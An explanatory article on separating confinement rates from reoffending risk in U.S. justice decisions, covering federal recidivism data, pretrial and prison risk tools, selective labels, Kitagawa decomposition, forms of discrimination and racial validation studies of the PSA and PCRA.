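# Intervention Rates and Statistical Risk in Justice Decisions: Probation, Confinement and the Evaluation of Risk Tools

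## Two different quantities: who is confined, and who reoffends

Courts and correctional agencies decide whether to confine people accused or convicted of crimes, and research on those decisions uses two measurements. A group's intervention rate is the share of its members who receive a given measure, such as probation or confinement in a jail, prison or juvenile facility. Probation is a sentence served under supervision in the community, and breaking its rules can lead to confinement. Risk is the probability that a person living in the community will experience a defined event, such as a new arrest within two years. Officials' decisions determine the intervention rate, while risk depends on what the person does afterwards and whether the police notice. Two groups can therefore have very different confinement rates but similar reoffending rates, or the reverse. Most of the evidence is American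 and concerns race.

*Recidivism of Federal Offenders Released in 2010* (Cotter, Semisch and Rutter, 2021) followed 32,135 U.S. citizens who left federal prison or began probation in 2010. Within eight years, police had rearrested 29.3 percent of the probationers and 53.0 percent of those released from prison, a difference that looks like evidence about risk.

Judges did not assign probation and prison at random, so the 24-point gap in rearrest rates does not show that prison makes people worse or that judges are good at identifying dangerous people. Under the federal guidelines, the recommended sentence rises with the seriousness of the offense and the length of the person's record. In fiscal year 2025, 56.0 percent of citizens in the lightest zone of the guidelines received only probation, compared with 3.6 percent in the heaviest, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas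 and Trials in Each Circuit and District*. People with longer records are also rearrested more often. In the 2010 group, the rate rose from 30.2 percent in the lowest of six criminal history categories to 76.2 percent in the highest. Part of the gap therefore almost certainly reflects differences that existed at sentencing. Rearrests were also counted from different points, from the start of the sentence for people on probation and from release for people in prison, whose terms averaged 59 months.

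### Four decisions and who makes them

The first decision is whether to release a person before trial. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study for Multnomah County, Oregon, reports that more than 10 million people a year are booked into jail in the United States, and that those still in jail usually see a judge within 24 to 36 hours. Local officers may prepare a record and a recommendation, and the prosecutor may argue for detention. The judge then releases the person, attaches conditions, sets money bail or orders detention. A person who cannot pay stays in jail even without a detention order.

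By the time a judge imposes a sentence, the prosecutor has usually chosen the charge and negotiated a plea. In fiscal year 2025, 97.7 percent of people sentenced in federal court had pleaded guilty. The charge can rule out probation, since some federal statutes forbid it. A federal probation officer also writes a presentence report, which draws on criminal records, schools, hospitals and family members.

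Probation can end in confinement through a third decision, revocation. *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026) reports that 3,030,500 adults were on probation at the end of 2024. A probation officer who learns of a breach can take no action, tighten the rules or report it. A prosecutor may then seek revocation, and a judge decides whether to grant it. The breach may be a new offense or a technical violation, such as a missed appointment, an unpaid fee or a failed drug test. The Council of State Governments Justice Center estimates that nearly 200,000 people entered prison in 2023 for violating probation or parole (supervision after prison), over 110,000 of them for technical violations.

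Confinement depends heavily on how officials respond to a breach. The CSG Justice Center's *Incarceration for Supervision Violations Continues to Drop but Varies by State* (2024) reports that prison admissions from supervision fell by a third between 2018 and 2021, while the probation population fell by only 16 percent and the parole population by 9 percent. Crime also fell during the pandemic, so changed behavior explains some of the drop. But courts had backlogs, and many officers changed how they responded to violations, which reduced the use of incarceration for minor ones.

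Juvenile courts call their equivalent of a sentence a disposition. An intake officer, often a probation officer, may settle the matter informally. A prosecutor decides whether to file a petition, and a judge decides whether the young person stays home, usually on probation, or goes to a facility.

These decisions overlap. In 10,166 of the 25,119 federal immigration cases in fiscal year 2025, the judge imposed "time served", meaning that the recorded prison term was custody the person had already completed. Anyone who studied only the sentence would attribute that confinement to the sentencing judge, when earlier decisions had produced it.

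### Rates, odds and ratios

Federal courts sentenced 66,662 people in fiscal year 2025 and gave 4,829 of them probation, an intervention rate of 7.2 percent. The rate for prison was 92.3 percent.

Nobody can observe one person's risk, so analysts estimate it from what happened to similar people. The 2010 group included 347 people who were under 21 at release and in the lowest criminal history category. Police rearrested 66.6 percent of them (about 231), so the estimate for the next person of that age and record is about two in three. The estimate depends on which event analysts count. Cotter and colleagues counted arrests because 44.1 percent of the charges in the records had no recorded outcome, and they note that arrests overstate reoffending, since not every arrest leads to a conviction.

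A base rate is the average risk in a group. In that same study, 15.6 percent of people had received probation and 84.4 percent prison, so the base rate for everyone is 0.156 × 29.3 plus 0.844 × 53.0, or 49.3 percent. The rate was 58.2 percent for Black people and 42.9 percent for White people. These averages combine people with different criminal histories. Only 30.0 percent of Black people were in the lowest criminal history category, compared with 52.7 percent of White people. Within the highest category, White people had the higher rate of new arrests, at 78.3 percent compared with 75.0 percent for Black people. A group's base rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk of a member whose record is known.

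There are three common ways to compare 58.2 percent with 42.9 percent. The difference is 15.3 percentage points. The relative risk is the ratio, 58.2 / 42.9 = 1.36, and analysts use this term for any event, including confinement. The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds are 58.2 / 41.8 = 1.39 for the Black group and 42.9 / 57.1 = 0.75 for the White group, so the odds ratio is 1.39 / 0.75 = 1.85.

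The measures differ much more when one group's rate is very low. In the lightest zone of the guidelines, 56.0 percent of citizens received probation alone, compared with 5.3 percent of non-citizens.

| | Rearrest within eight years | Probation as the only sentence, lightest zone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data from | Cotter and colleagues | U.S. Sentencing Commission |
| Rates | Black 58.2%, White 42.9% | Citizens 56.0%, non-citizens 5.3% |
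| Difference | 15.3 points | 50.7 points |
| Relative risk | 1.36 | 10.5 |
| Odds ratio | 1.85 | 23 |
| Relative risk of the opposite event | 1.37 (no rearrest, White to Black) | 2.2 (no such sentence, non-citizens to citizens) |

Citizens were ten and a half times as likely as non-citizens to get probation alone, and non-citizens were about twice as likely as citizens not to get it, though both figures describe the same gap. The odds ratio, 23, stays the same size whichever outcome the analyst counts (switching outcomes only inverts it), but it does not mean that citizens were "23 times as likely" to get probation alone. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023), for instance, describes Black men as 23.4 percent "less likely" than comparable White men to get probation, but explains the matching chart in terms of odds.

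Reporting confinement and rearrest on different scales can make equal gaps look different. Suppose that judges confined 58.2 percent of one group and 42.9 percent of another, and that the same percentages of each group were rearrested. An analyst who reported an odds ratio of 1.85 for confinement and a relative risk of 1.36 for rearrest would wrongly suggest that the judges had exaggerated the difference in risk.

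The citizenship gap also contains no information about rearrest. Its most likely source is immigration law, since a judge has little reason to order years of local supervision for someone the government is about to deport. The effect of immigration law is part of decision practice, which covers everything besides risk that determines what a person receives, including rules, thresholds, local custom and discretion.

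### What a risk tool produces

A risk tool is a scored checklist or statistical model that estimates a person's risk. A simple example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial. According to the *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*, the PSA's developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions to build separate scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The scores use nine factors covering age, the current charge and past record, but not race or gender.

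The new-arrest score adds 3 points for a charge already pending at the time of the alleged offense, 2 for being 22 or younger, and 1 for a prior misdemeanor conviction. A 22-year-old with a pending charge, a prior misdemeanor conviction and no other scored factors has 6 of 13 possible points and falls in group 4 of 6. The group reflects the rate at which earlier defendants with similar totals had new arrests. Lovins and Magnuson stress that it is not a forecast for the individual. COMPAS, the tool in the best-known dispute over race and risk scores, also sorts people into bands.

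The consequence attached to each group is then a policy choice. In Multnomah County, which adopted the PSA in June 2023 and was still using it when Lovins and Magnuson published in January 2026, officers look up the two main scores on a locally written grid and recommend a level of monitoring, from none to weekly phone calls with a possible monthly visit. The judge decides on release without using the scores and consults them only to set the intensity of monitoring. Another county could use the same scores and attach detention to group 6. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the tool's official description, also describes judges weighing the result with other information. A decision that departs from the recommendation tied to the score is called an override.

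Prisons also use such tools. The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores people in its custody with PATTERN, whose current version dates from May 2022, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the U.S. Government Accountability Office. PATTERN combines 15 factors, 11 of which can change during the sentence, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. The risk level affects time in custody because eligible prisoners earn credits toward an earlier transfer or release, but those at medium or high risk must petition the warden to have the credits applied.

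Louisiana has gone further by letting a risk score rule out parole. Under a 2024 law, people already in its prisons can seek parole only if a computerized system called TIGER rates them low risk. National experts told the news organization ProPublica that no other state uses scores to rule out large parts of its prison population automatically. The system takes no account of a prisoner's efforts at rehabilitation. The low-risk requirement remains in 2026. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) lists it among the conditions for parole of people imprisoned for juvenile offenses.

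### The outcomes that nobody sees

All of these tools, and all tests of them, depend on records of what people did in the community. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or be arrested again on the street, so detention removes that person's outcome from the data. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, "label" being the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats it as a form of censoring, in which earlier bail decisions keep researchers from observing the events the tools are meant to predict.

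Suppose judges release 60 of 100 people with the same score and detain the other 40. Police rearrest 18 of the 60, a rate of 30 percent. Had judges released everyone, the total could have been anything from 18 (if none of the detained were rearrested) to 58 (if all of them were). If judges held the 40 because they saw real danger that the score misses, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the true risk at that score is above 30 percent. If the 40 could not afford bail, 30 percent may be about right. Now suppose judges release 90 of a second group of 100 with the same score, and police rearrest 27. The observed rate is again 30 percent, but the possible total ranges only from 27 to 37 because judges detained fewer people. Rearrest data therefore leave more uncertainty about the risk of groups that judges confine more often.

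More data of the same kind will not fix this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on released people answers a different question from the intended one. In the bail setting, it estimates the chance of rearrest among people whom a judge was already willing to release. Common statistical corrections give extra weight to the few released people who resemble the detained, which requires every kind of person to have some chance of release. New Hampshire can deny release to defendants arrested for murder or for an alleged breach of a domestic violence protective order, so there may be no similar released defendants to reweight. Even with data from a randomized trial of the PSA in Wisconsin, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) has no record of what defendants whom the judge required to post cash would have done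 after release on a signed promise.

A risk figure should therefore specify the decision it assumes, as well as the event and the period. Confinement prevents some offending in the community for as long as it lasts. Supervision can add to recorded violations, because it creates rules that an unsupervised person cannot break. The rearrest figures for the 2010 federal group include arrests for alleged supervision violations, and such a violation was the most serious matter on record for 8.1 percent of the people rearrested. The CSG Justice Center cites research in which people under closer supervision failed more often, and in which fewer conditions and fewer meetings improved success rates. The same person can thus have one risk if released unconditionally and another if required to make a weekly call, and scores from a tool trained on closely supervised people will reflect the effects of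 that supervision.

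## How a small gap in risk can become a large gap in confinement

A judge who knows the risk of everyone who comes to court still needs a way to turn risk into a decision. The simplest is a threshold, where the judge confines people whose risk is above a set level and releases those below it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) derives such a rule for detention before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant prevents p violent crimes on average at a cost of c, so it is worthwhile only when p exceeds c. A judge who would detain up to four people to prevent one violent crime has a c of 0.25 and a threshold of 25 percent.

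The derivation assumes that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detention is equally costly for everyone, though Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that relaxing these assumptions barely changes the formal results. The derivation also leaves out the long-run effects of a detention policy.

A court has many judges, and their thresholds differ. Suppose 10 percent of judges would confine someone whose risk is 10 percent, another 30 percent would confine only once risk reached 30 percent, another 40 percent only once it reached 60 percent, and the remaining 20 percent would not confine even then. A person's chance of confinement is then 10 percent at a risk of 10 percent, 40 percent at a risk of 30 percent, and 80 percent at a risk of 60 percent. These probabilities describe the court as a whole. If every judge used the same threshold, the chance of confinement would jump from 0 to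 100 percent at that threshold.

A group's confinement rate follows from two things, how its members are spread across risk levels and what the court does at each level:

confinement rate = sum over risk levels of (share of the group at that level × probability of confinement at that level)

Replacing the probability of confinement at each risk level with the risk itself gives the group's base rate. Two groups can differ in the share of people at each risk level (the risk mix), in the probability of confinement at each level (decision practice), or in both.

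### Groups A and B

Take two invented groups of 1,000 people, each divided into three risk bands.

| Risk of rearrest if released | People in A | Confined in A | People in B | Confined in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| 30% | 300 | 120 (40%) | 300 | 180 (60%) |
| 60% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 300 | 255 (85%) |
| Whole group | 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 1,000 | 515 (51.5%) |

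If the court released everyone, police would rearrest 50 + 90 + 120 = 260 people in A and 40 + 90 + 180 = 310 in B. The base rates are 26 percent in A and 31 percent in B, a difference of 5 percentage points and an odds ratio of (0.31 / 0.69) / (0.26 / 0.74), or about 1.28. The confinement rates are 33 percent in A and 51.5 percent in B, a difference of 18.5 percentage points and an odds ratio of about 2.16.

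Unequal treatment accounts for nearly all of the increase in the odds ratio from 1.28 to 2.16 in this example. If the court applied A's probabilities to both groups, it would confine 33 percent of A and 40 percent of B, an odds ratio of 1.35. If it applied B's probabilities to both, the rates would be 45 and 51.5 percent, an odds ratio of 1.30.

But a sharp threshold can widen the gap even when judges treat both groups the same. If every judge confined only people in the top band, the confinement rates would be 20 percent for A and 30 percent for B, with an odds ratio of 1.71. The 5-point gap in risk becomes a 10-point gap in confinement because the groups differ most in the band where the threshold falls. So a larger odds ratio for confinement than for risk is not, on its own, evidence that judges held the groups to different standards.

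The effect can be large with real risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate each person's chance of arrest for a violent crime within two years, without using race. They then set a single threshold to detain the riskiest 30 percent, which would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of White defendants. Black defendants more often had high estimated risks, partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests. Because no judge made these decisions, the 22-point gap comes entirely from applying one threshold to two different distributions of estimated risk.

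### Splitting the gap

A method that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 can show how much of the 18.5-point gap between A and B comes from risk and how much from practice. She published it for problems such as comparing death rates in populations of different ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that it requires only the rates and the sizes of the categories. A court could therefore publish a table like the one above and let outsiders do the calculation without seeing anyone's file.

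Changing one thing at a time splits the gap between A's rate of 33 percent and B's rate of 51.5 percent into two parts. If A had B's risk mix but kept its own probabilities of confinement, the court would confine 40 + 120 + 240 = 400 people, or 40 percent, so the risk mix accounts for 7 points. Switching to B's probabilities as well raises the rate from 40 to 51.5 percent, so practice accounts for the other 11.5 points.

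The steps can also be taken in the other order, first applying B's probabilities to A's risk mix. The court then confines 100 + 180 + 170 = 450 people, or 45 percent, so practice accounts for 12 points. Changing the mix raises the rate from 45 to 51.5 percent, so risk accounts for the other 6.5 points.

The answers differ because the effect of a change in risk mix depends on which practice is applied. Going from A's mix to B's moves 100 people from the lowest band to the highest. Each move raises a person's chance of confinement from 10 to 80 percent under A's practice, so the 100 moves add 70 confinements. The chance rises from 20 to 85 percent under B's practice, so the same moves add 65. Kitagawa's two-part formula averages the two answers, giving 6.75 points for risk and 11.75 for practice. Her three-part version separates out the interaction, giving 7 points for risk, 12 for practice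 and −0.5 for the interaction.

The two orders also correspond to different policy questions. A court that began treating B the way it treats A would confine 115 fewer people per 1,000 in B, while one that began treating A the way it treats B would confine 120 more per 1,000 in A. The calculation that changes the risk mix first fits a reform meant to reduce confinement.

Economists use a regression version of the method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, and usually call the two parts "explained" and "unexplained". These labels can mislead because the unexplained part includes any error in measuring risk as well as any unequal treatment.

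Such errors can make the part due to risk look too large or too small. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn that police often arrest Black and White people at different rates for the same offense, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. Suppose this has put 100 people in B's top band who belong in the middle one. B's true mix is then 400, 400 and 200, and its true base rate is 28 percent. Applying A's probabilities to that mix gives a confinement rate of 36 percent. The part due to risk shrinks from 7 points to 3, and the part due to practice grows from 11.5 to 15.5. Judges may also see real signs of danger that the bands don't reflect. If such signs were more common in B, some of the 11.5 points would be due to risk.

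### Equal risk, unequal confinement, and the reverse

Groups with the same base rate can have very different confinement rates if judges treat them differently. For example, applying A's and B's practices to A's risk mix produces confinement rates of 33 and 45 percent. The rates can also differ under a single threshold. Suppose everyone in group C has a risk of 30 percent, while group D has 600 people at 10 percent and 400 at 60 percent. Both groups have a base rate of 30 percent. A threshold of 50 percent confines nobody in C and 40 percent of D. A threshold of 20 percent confines everyone in C and still 40 percent of D. The choice of threshold therefore determines which group has the higher confinement rate.

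C and D also show how much the order of the decomposition can matter. Suppose judges use the 20 percent threshold for C and the 50 percent threshold for D, so that they confine all of C and 40 percent of D. If we start with C and change the risk mix first, the rate drops from 100 to 40 percent. Changing the threshold then makes no difference, so risk seems to account for the whole gap. If we change the threshold first, the rate drops from 100 percent to zero, and changing the mix then raises it to 40 percent. In that order, practice accounts for a 100-point drop and risk for a 40-point rise.

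In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in the difference between men's and women's death rates in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one hospital dataset. With ordinary linear regression, at least one part of the decomposition changed sign in 27 subsets, although only 2 of the reversals were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. With a large pretrained model, the counts were 76 and 19. Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both orders, because averaging two answers with opposite signs hides the disagreement. A reversal cannot happen with A and B, because B's risk mix is higher throughout and both practices confine more people as risk rises.

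Conversely, equal confinement rates can hide unequal standards when the groups differ in risk. Suppose a court decides to confine the riskiest 30 percent of each group. In B, it confines everyone in the top band and nobody else. In A, the top band has only 200 people, so the court adds 100 of the 300 in the middle band. A person with a 30 percent risk therefore has a one-in-three chance of confinement in A and none in B.

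Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, among rules that detain equal shares of each group, the one with the greatest net benefit sets a separate threshold for each group, and these thresholds will almost never be the same. Using the Broward data, they estimated that equalizing detention rates while still detaining 30 percent of defendants overall would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9 percent. About 17 percent of the people detained would have been released under a single threshold. Confinement rates alone, whether equal or unequal, therefore do not show whether groups are treated equally. A legislature might still choose equal rates, for example because it believes that the risk estimates carry forward past injustice, but it should know that it is choosing different thresholds.

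Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about what "equal risk" should mean. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compare defendants by what they would do if released. They measure the difference in release rates among people who would miss court or be rearrested, and the difference among people who would not, and then average the two. Under the rule that confines only the top band, the court confines 80 of the 740 people in A who would not be rearrested, or 11 percent, and 120 of the 690 in B, or 17 percent. Among people who would be rearrested, it confines 46 percent in A and 58 percent in B. Arnold and colleagues' measure would attribute about 8 points of the 10-point gap to disparate impact, the legal term for an unjustified harmful effect of a rule that is neutral on its face. The decomposition by risk band would attribute none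 of the gap to practice.

The Broward data show the same pattern. Under the single threshold, 32 percent of Black defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime would have been detained, compared with 14 percent of White defendants with no such arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider such figures poor evidence about thresholds, because the figures depend on how far people's risks are from the threshold as well as on where it is set.

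A judge can estimate a person's risk but cannot know the outcome, so comparing people at equal risk is the better test of whether the judge applied one standard. Comparing people with the same outcome better shows which group bears more of the mistaken confinement. It also catches cases where the risk estimates rest on worse information for one group, which risk bands can miss. Arnold and colleagues stress that neither kind of equality would mean the underlying differences in behavior are innate, since policing, housing and labor markets may all have contributed to them.

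### Where a practice gap comes from

In the middle band, the court confines 120 of A's 300 people and 180 of B's 300, although everyone in the band has a 30 percent risk. Several different processes can produce these numbers.

Prejudice is the simplest explanation. If a fifth of the judges confine people with a 30 percent risk when they belong to B but release them when they belong to A, the court confines 60 extra people in B. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, after Gary Becker's 1957 account of decision-makers who sacrifice their own goals to avoid dealing with a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Becker's concept did not require hostility and also covered people who act out of ignorance, so it includes a judge with a false stereotype about B.

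Statistical discrimination is the use of accurate group averages to judge individuals. Suppose that judges cannot see anyone's true risk. They estimate it from a file, and because files are unreliable, they average that estimate with the base rate of the person's group, which is 26 percent for A and 31 percent for B. They confine anyone whose averaged risk is at least 30 percent. A member of A is therefore confined if the file estimate is at least 34 percent, because (34 + 26) / 2 = 30, while a member of B is confined if it is at least 29 percent, because (29 + 31) / 2 = 30. If a member of each group has an identical file with an estimate of 32 percent, judges confine only the member of B, even though they are using accurate base rates for both groups.

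Arnold and colleagues state that the law bars American bail judges from discriminating by race, even when race contains information about risk. Using sex to estimate risk is more contested in practice. Women are typically less likely than men with similar records to commit a future violent crime, so a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for women and men for that reason.

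Suppose that files on members of B are noisier, perhaps because they come from agencies that keep poor records, and that judges therefore give the file a weight of only one quarter and the base rate three quarters. With the same 30 percent threshold, a member of B now faces confinement once the file indicates a 27 percent risk. The effect reverses if the threshold is 40 percent. A member of A then faces confinement once the file indicates 54 percent, and a member of B at 49 percent if the file is equally reliable but 67 percent if it is noisier. Noise pulls every estimate toward the group's average, so it leads to more confinement when the average is above the threshold and less when it is below. Using New York bail data, Arnold and colleagues estimated that noisier information about Black defendants reduced the disparity.

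A decision-maker can also create the noise deliberately. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all White defendants, in a setting where 20 percent of each group reoffends. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores prior arrests for White defendants and labels them all 20 percent. The official then applies a 30 percent threshold to both groups and detains the high-risk Black defendants but no White defendants, even though every label is accurate on average.

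### A neutral rule and an unequal record

The 120 and 180 confinements can also arise when judges ignore group membership. Suppose the court confines everyone in the middle band who has a prior arrest. Suppose also that police patrol B's neighborhoods more heavily, so 180 of B's 300 people in the band have a prior arrest, compared with 120 of A's 300. Everyone in the band has the same risk and the court applies the same rule to all of them, yet it confines 40 percent of A's members in the band and 60 percent of B's.

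In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) formally define this. Direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats two people differently who have the same file but belong to different groups. Total discrimination is the difference in treatment between equally qualified people from different groups. Systemic discrimination is the difference that would remain between them if the decision-maker applied the same rule to both groups, because their files differ. In the prior-arrest example, direct discrimination is zero, so all 20 points are systemic. When both kinds are present, they add up to total discrimination, and the split between them depends on the order of the steps, just as it does for A and B.

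These definitions depend on what the researcher chooses to count as "equally qualified". The rule above is discriminatory if it means having the same risk, but cannot be if it means having the same record, because everyone with the same record gets the same decision. If the researcher treats everyone as equally qualified, the whole 18.5-point gap between A and B counts as discrimination, including the part due to risk. Two studies of the same court can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake. Controlling for criminal history, a standard step in studies of court records, also removes any disparity that operates through criminal history. Arnold and colleagues call this included variables bias. Failing to account for real differences in risk causes the opposite problem, omitted variables bias.

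The best-known legal case of this kind is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black workers. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the requirement was illegal, whatever the company's motives, because it had little to do with job performance.

A judge who knows that police records overstate the risk of people in B could discount those records, but that would mean treating identical files differently. Bohren and colleagues also found in a hiring experiment that information about past bias may not be enough to make people correct for it. They asked 208 hiring managers to rate invented resumes on a scale of 1 to 10, some with names typical of White applicants and some with names typical of Black applicants. In one set, the resumes with Black names also had less work experience, in line with an earlier study in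 which employers had turned away equally qualified Black applicants more often. The managers knew about that study but still rated these resumes 0.46 points lower than those with White names. The difference in work experience accounted for 0.39 points of this gap, and the name alone accounted for about 0.08, too little to distinguish from chance. In the journal version, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) report a field experiment in which discrimination against inexperienced workers kept them from gaining the experience that later employers rewarded.

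Criminal records could accumulate in a similar way, with one arrest making confinement more likely after the next. But a prior arrest predicts rearrest, whereas a diploma at Duke Power predicted almost nothing about job performance, so the hiring results cannot show how large this effect is in courts. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) similarly notes that a risk tool that never uses race can still carry forward earlier unjust treatment through a person's prior record.

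### Differences between places

Finally, geography could produce the confinement rates in the middle band. Suppose one county confines everyone with a 30 percent risk and another confines none of them. If 40 percent of A's people and 60 percent of B's live in the stricter county, the confinement rates in the band are again 40 and 60 percent, even though each county treats A and B the same.

Federal districts all work under the same statute and use the same risk tool. Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp (2022), in *Place Matters*, examined recommendations that federal pretrial officers made to judges about 149,816 Black and White citizens from 2015 to 2019. The officers recommended detention for 62.2 percent of Black defendants and 46.4 percent of White defendants, a relative risk of 1.34. The ratio varied widely between districts, averaging 1.49 and exceeding 2 in about ten of them.

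Skeem and colleagues deliberately did not adjust these figures for risk, so they do not measure a practice gap. Black defendants had an average score of 8.3 on the federal risk tool, compared with 6.6 for White defendants. The ratios tended to be higher in districts where officers recommended detention less often (a correlation of −0.41). Skeem and colleagues suggest that officers in those districts must make more judgments about whom to release, which leaves more room for disparity. Some of the pattern could be arithmetic. If a court confines only the top band, it holds 20 percent of A and 30 percent of B, a ratio of 1.5. If it confines the top two bands, it holds 50 and 60 percent, a ratio of 1.2. In both cases, the gap is 10 percentage points and judges apply the same threshold to everyone.

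Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp (2023), in *Understanding racial disparities in pretrial detention recommendations to shape policy reform*, analyzed nearly the same cases to find out how the disparity arose. Up to 79 percent of it operated through official policy, mainly through the weight that policy gives to criminal history. The disparity was widest in ambiguous cases, including those of defendants with little or no record, where officers had the most discretion. Criminal history helps to predict rearrest, but it also reflects earlier decisions by police and prosecutors. The 79 percent therefore combines differences in risk with systemic discrimination, and does not measure how much of the disparity is justified by risk.

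The table for A and B is enough to separate risk from practice but not to identify the source of the practice gap, since each of these processes can produce 120 and 180 confinements among people with the same risk. More detailed tables can identify some sources, and the Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* explains how to extend Kitagawa's arithmetic to several factors at once. Dividing each band by county would show that the 20-point difference in the geographical example comes from where people live, because the two groups would have identical rates within each county. Dividing each band by prior arrest would likewise account for the gap under the neutral rule. Gaps caused by prejudice or by judges' use of accurate group averages would remain, because in both cases judges treat people with the same risk, record and county differently. Gaps caused by noisier files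 can remain too. To separate prejudice from accurate averages, researchers need other evidence, such as the later conduct of people whom judges narrowly decided to release.

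## Validation studies: what a risk score shows about group differences

The calculations for groups A and B treated everyone's risk as known. Courts have only estimates, often scores from a risk tool. If those scores are too high for one group, some of the apparent gap in risk comes from error in the tool. Researchers look for such errors by validating the tool. They score a large number of people, follow them in the community for a fixed period, record new arrests, and compare the scores with the arrests in each group.

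### What a validation study measures

A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. To check this, a researcher might compare the rearrest rates of Black and White people who scored 4. Calibration lets a judge interpret a score without knowing the person's race. But if two groups had the same overall reoffending rate, a tool that gave everyone the same score would also be calibrated, yet useless for deciding whom to release.

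Researchers therefore also measure how well a tool ranks people, usually with the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. In practice a tool cannot reach 1.0, because some people with a 10 percent risk do have a new arrest and many people with a 60 percent risk do not. Even a tool that put everyone in groups A and B in the correct risk band would have an AUC of only about 0.75 in A and 0.76 in B.

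The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A tool could overstate the risk of every Black defendant by half and still have the same AUC for Black and White defendants, so equal AUCs do not show that a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

The standard test for predictive bias comes from education. In 1968 the psychologist T. Anne Cleary compared the college grades of Black and White students who had the same scores on an admission test. She counted a test as biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for one group. For risk tools, the test uses logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a new arrest change with each factor. *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) fits four models, using race alone, the score alone, both together, and both with an interaction between them. If race still predicts arrest in a model that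 includes the score, people with the same score have different chances of arrest depending on their race. The interaction shows whether that difference grows or shrinks as scores rise.

### The same test in three places

*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) used this approach on 34,794 people under federal supervision. The scores came from the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which the federal courts' administrative office developed to guide supervision after a conviction. They strongly predicted new arrests for both Black and White people, and a given score corresponded to essentially the same probability of a new arrest in both groups.

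Black people nevertheless scored higher on average, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations, and the two groups' scores overlapped by 86.5 percent. The difference matters more at a high threshold. If scores followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups and 16 percent of White people scored above a threshold, about 25 percent of Black people would too. Skeem and Lowenkamp traced 66 percent of the difference in scores to criminal history. They argue that criminal history helps to account for the relationship between race and future arrest, and so is not just a stand-in for race.

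These results apply to people already under community supervision. Lowenkamp, who worked for the office that developed the PCRA, advised against using it to choose sentences or release dates until researchers had studied those uses.

Hamilton found that the same tool can perform differently in different places. She examined the new-arrest score of the PSA, the pretrial tool described earlier, in two court systems that use it. Her data covered 36,298 released defendants in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, and 161,330 in Kentucky. The Cook County defendants were 82 percent Black, and the Kentucky defendants were 83 percent White. She combined the PSA's six risk groups into low, medium and high.

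| | Cook County, White | Cook County, Black | Kentucky, White | Kentucky, Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest, all released defendants | 13.2% | 19.9% | 10.7% | 11.1% |
| New arrest, low risk | 8.6% | 14.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| New arrest, medium risk | 16.1% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| New arrest, high risk | 23.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 21.0% |
| Share rated high risk | 9.1% | 12.5% | 9.9% | 16.2% |
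| AUC | 0.608 | 0.563 | 0.630 | 0.637 |

In Cook County, Black defendants' odds of a new arrest were 1.64 times those of White defendants overall, and 1.48 times after controlling for risk category. The scores therefore understated Black defendants' risk of arrest. In Kentucky, the odds ratio within risk categories was 0.90, so the scores slightly overstated Black defendants' risk.

Applying the White arrest rate in each category to the Black defendants in that category shows how large these errors are. In Cook County, this gives an expected arrest rate of 14.8 percent for Black defendants, about 5 points below their actual rate. Most of the 6.7-point gap in base rates is therefore between Black and White defendants in the same category. In Kentucky, the expected rate is 12.1 percent, 1 point above the actual rate. That error is small but statistically significant because there are so many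 cases.

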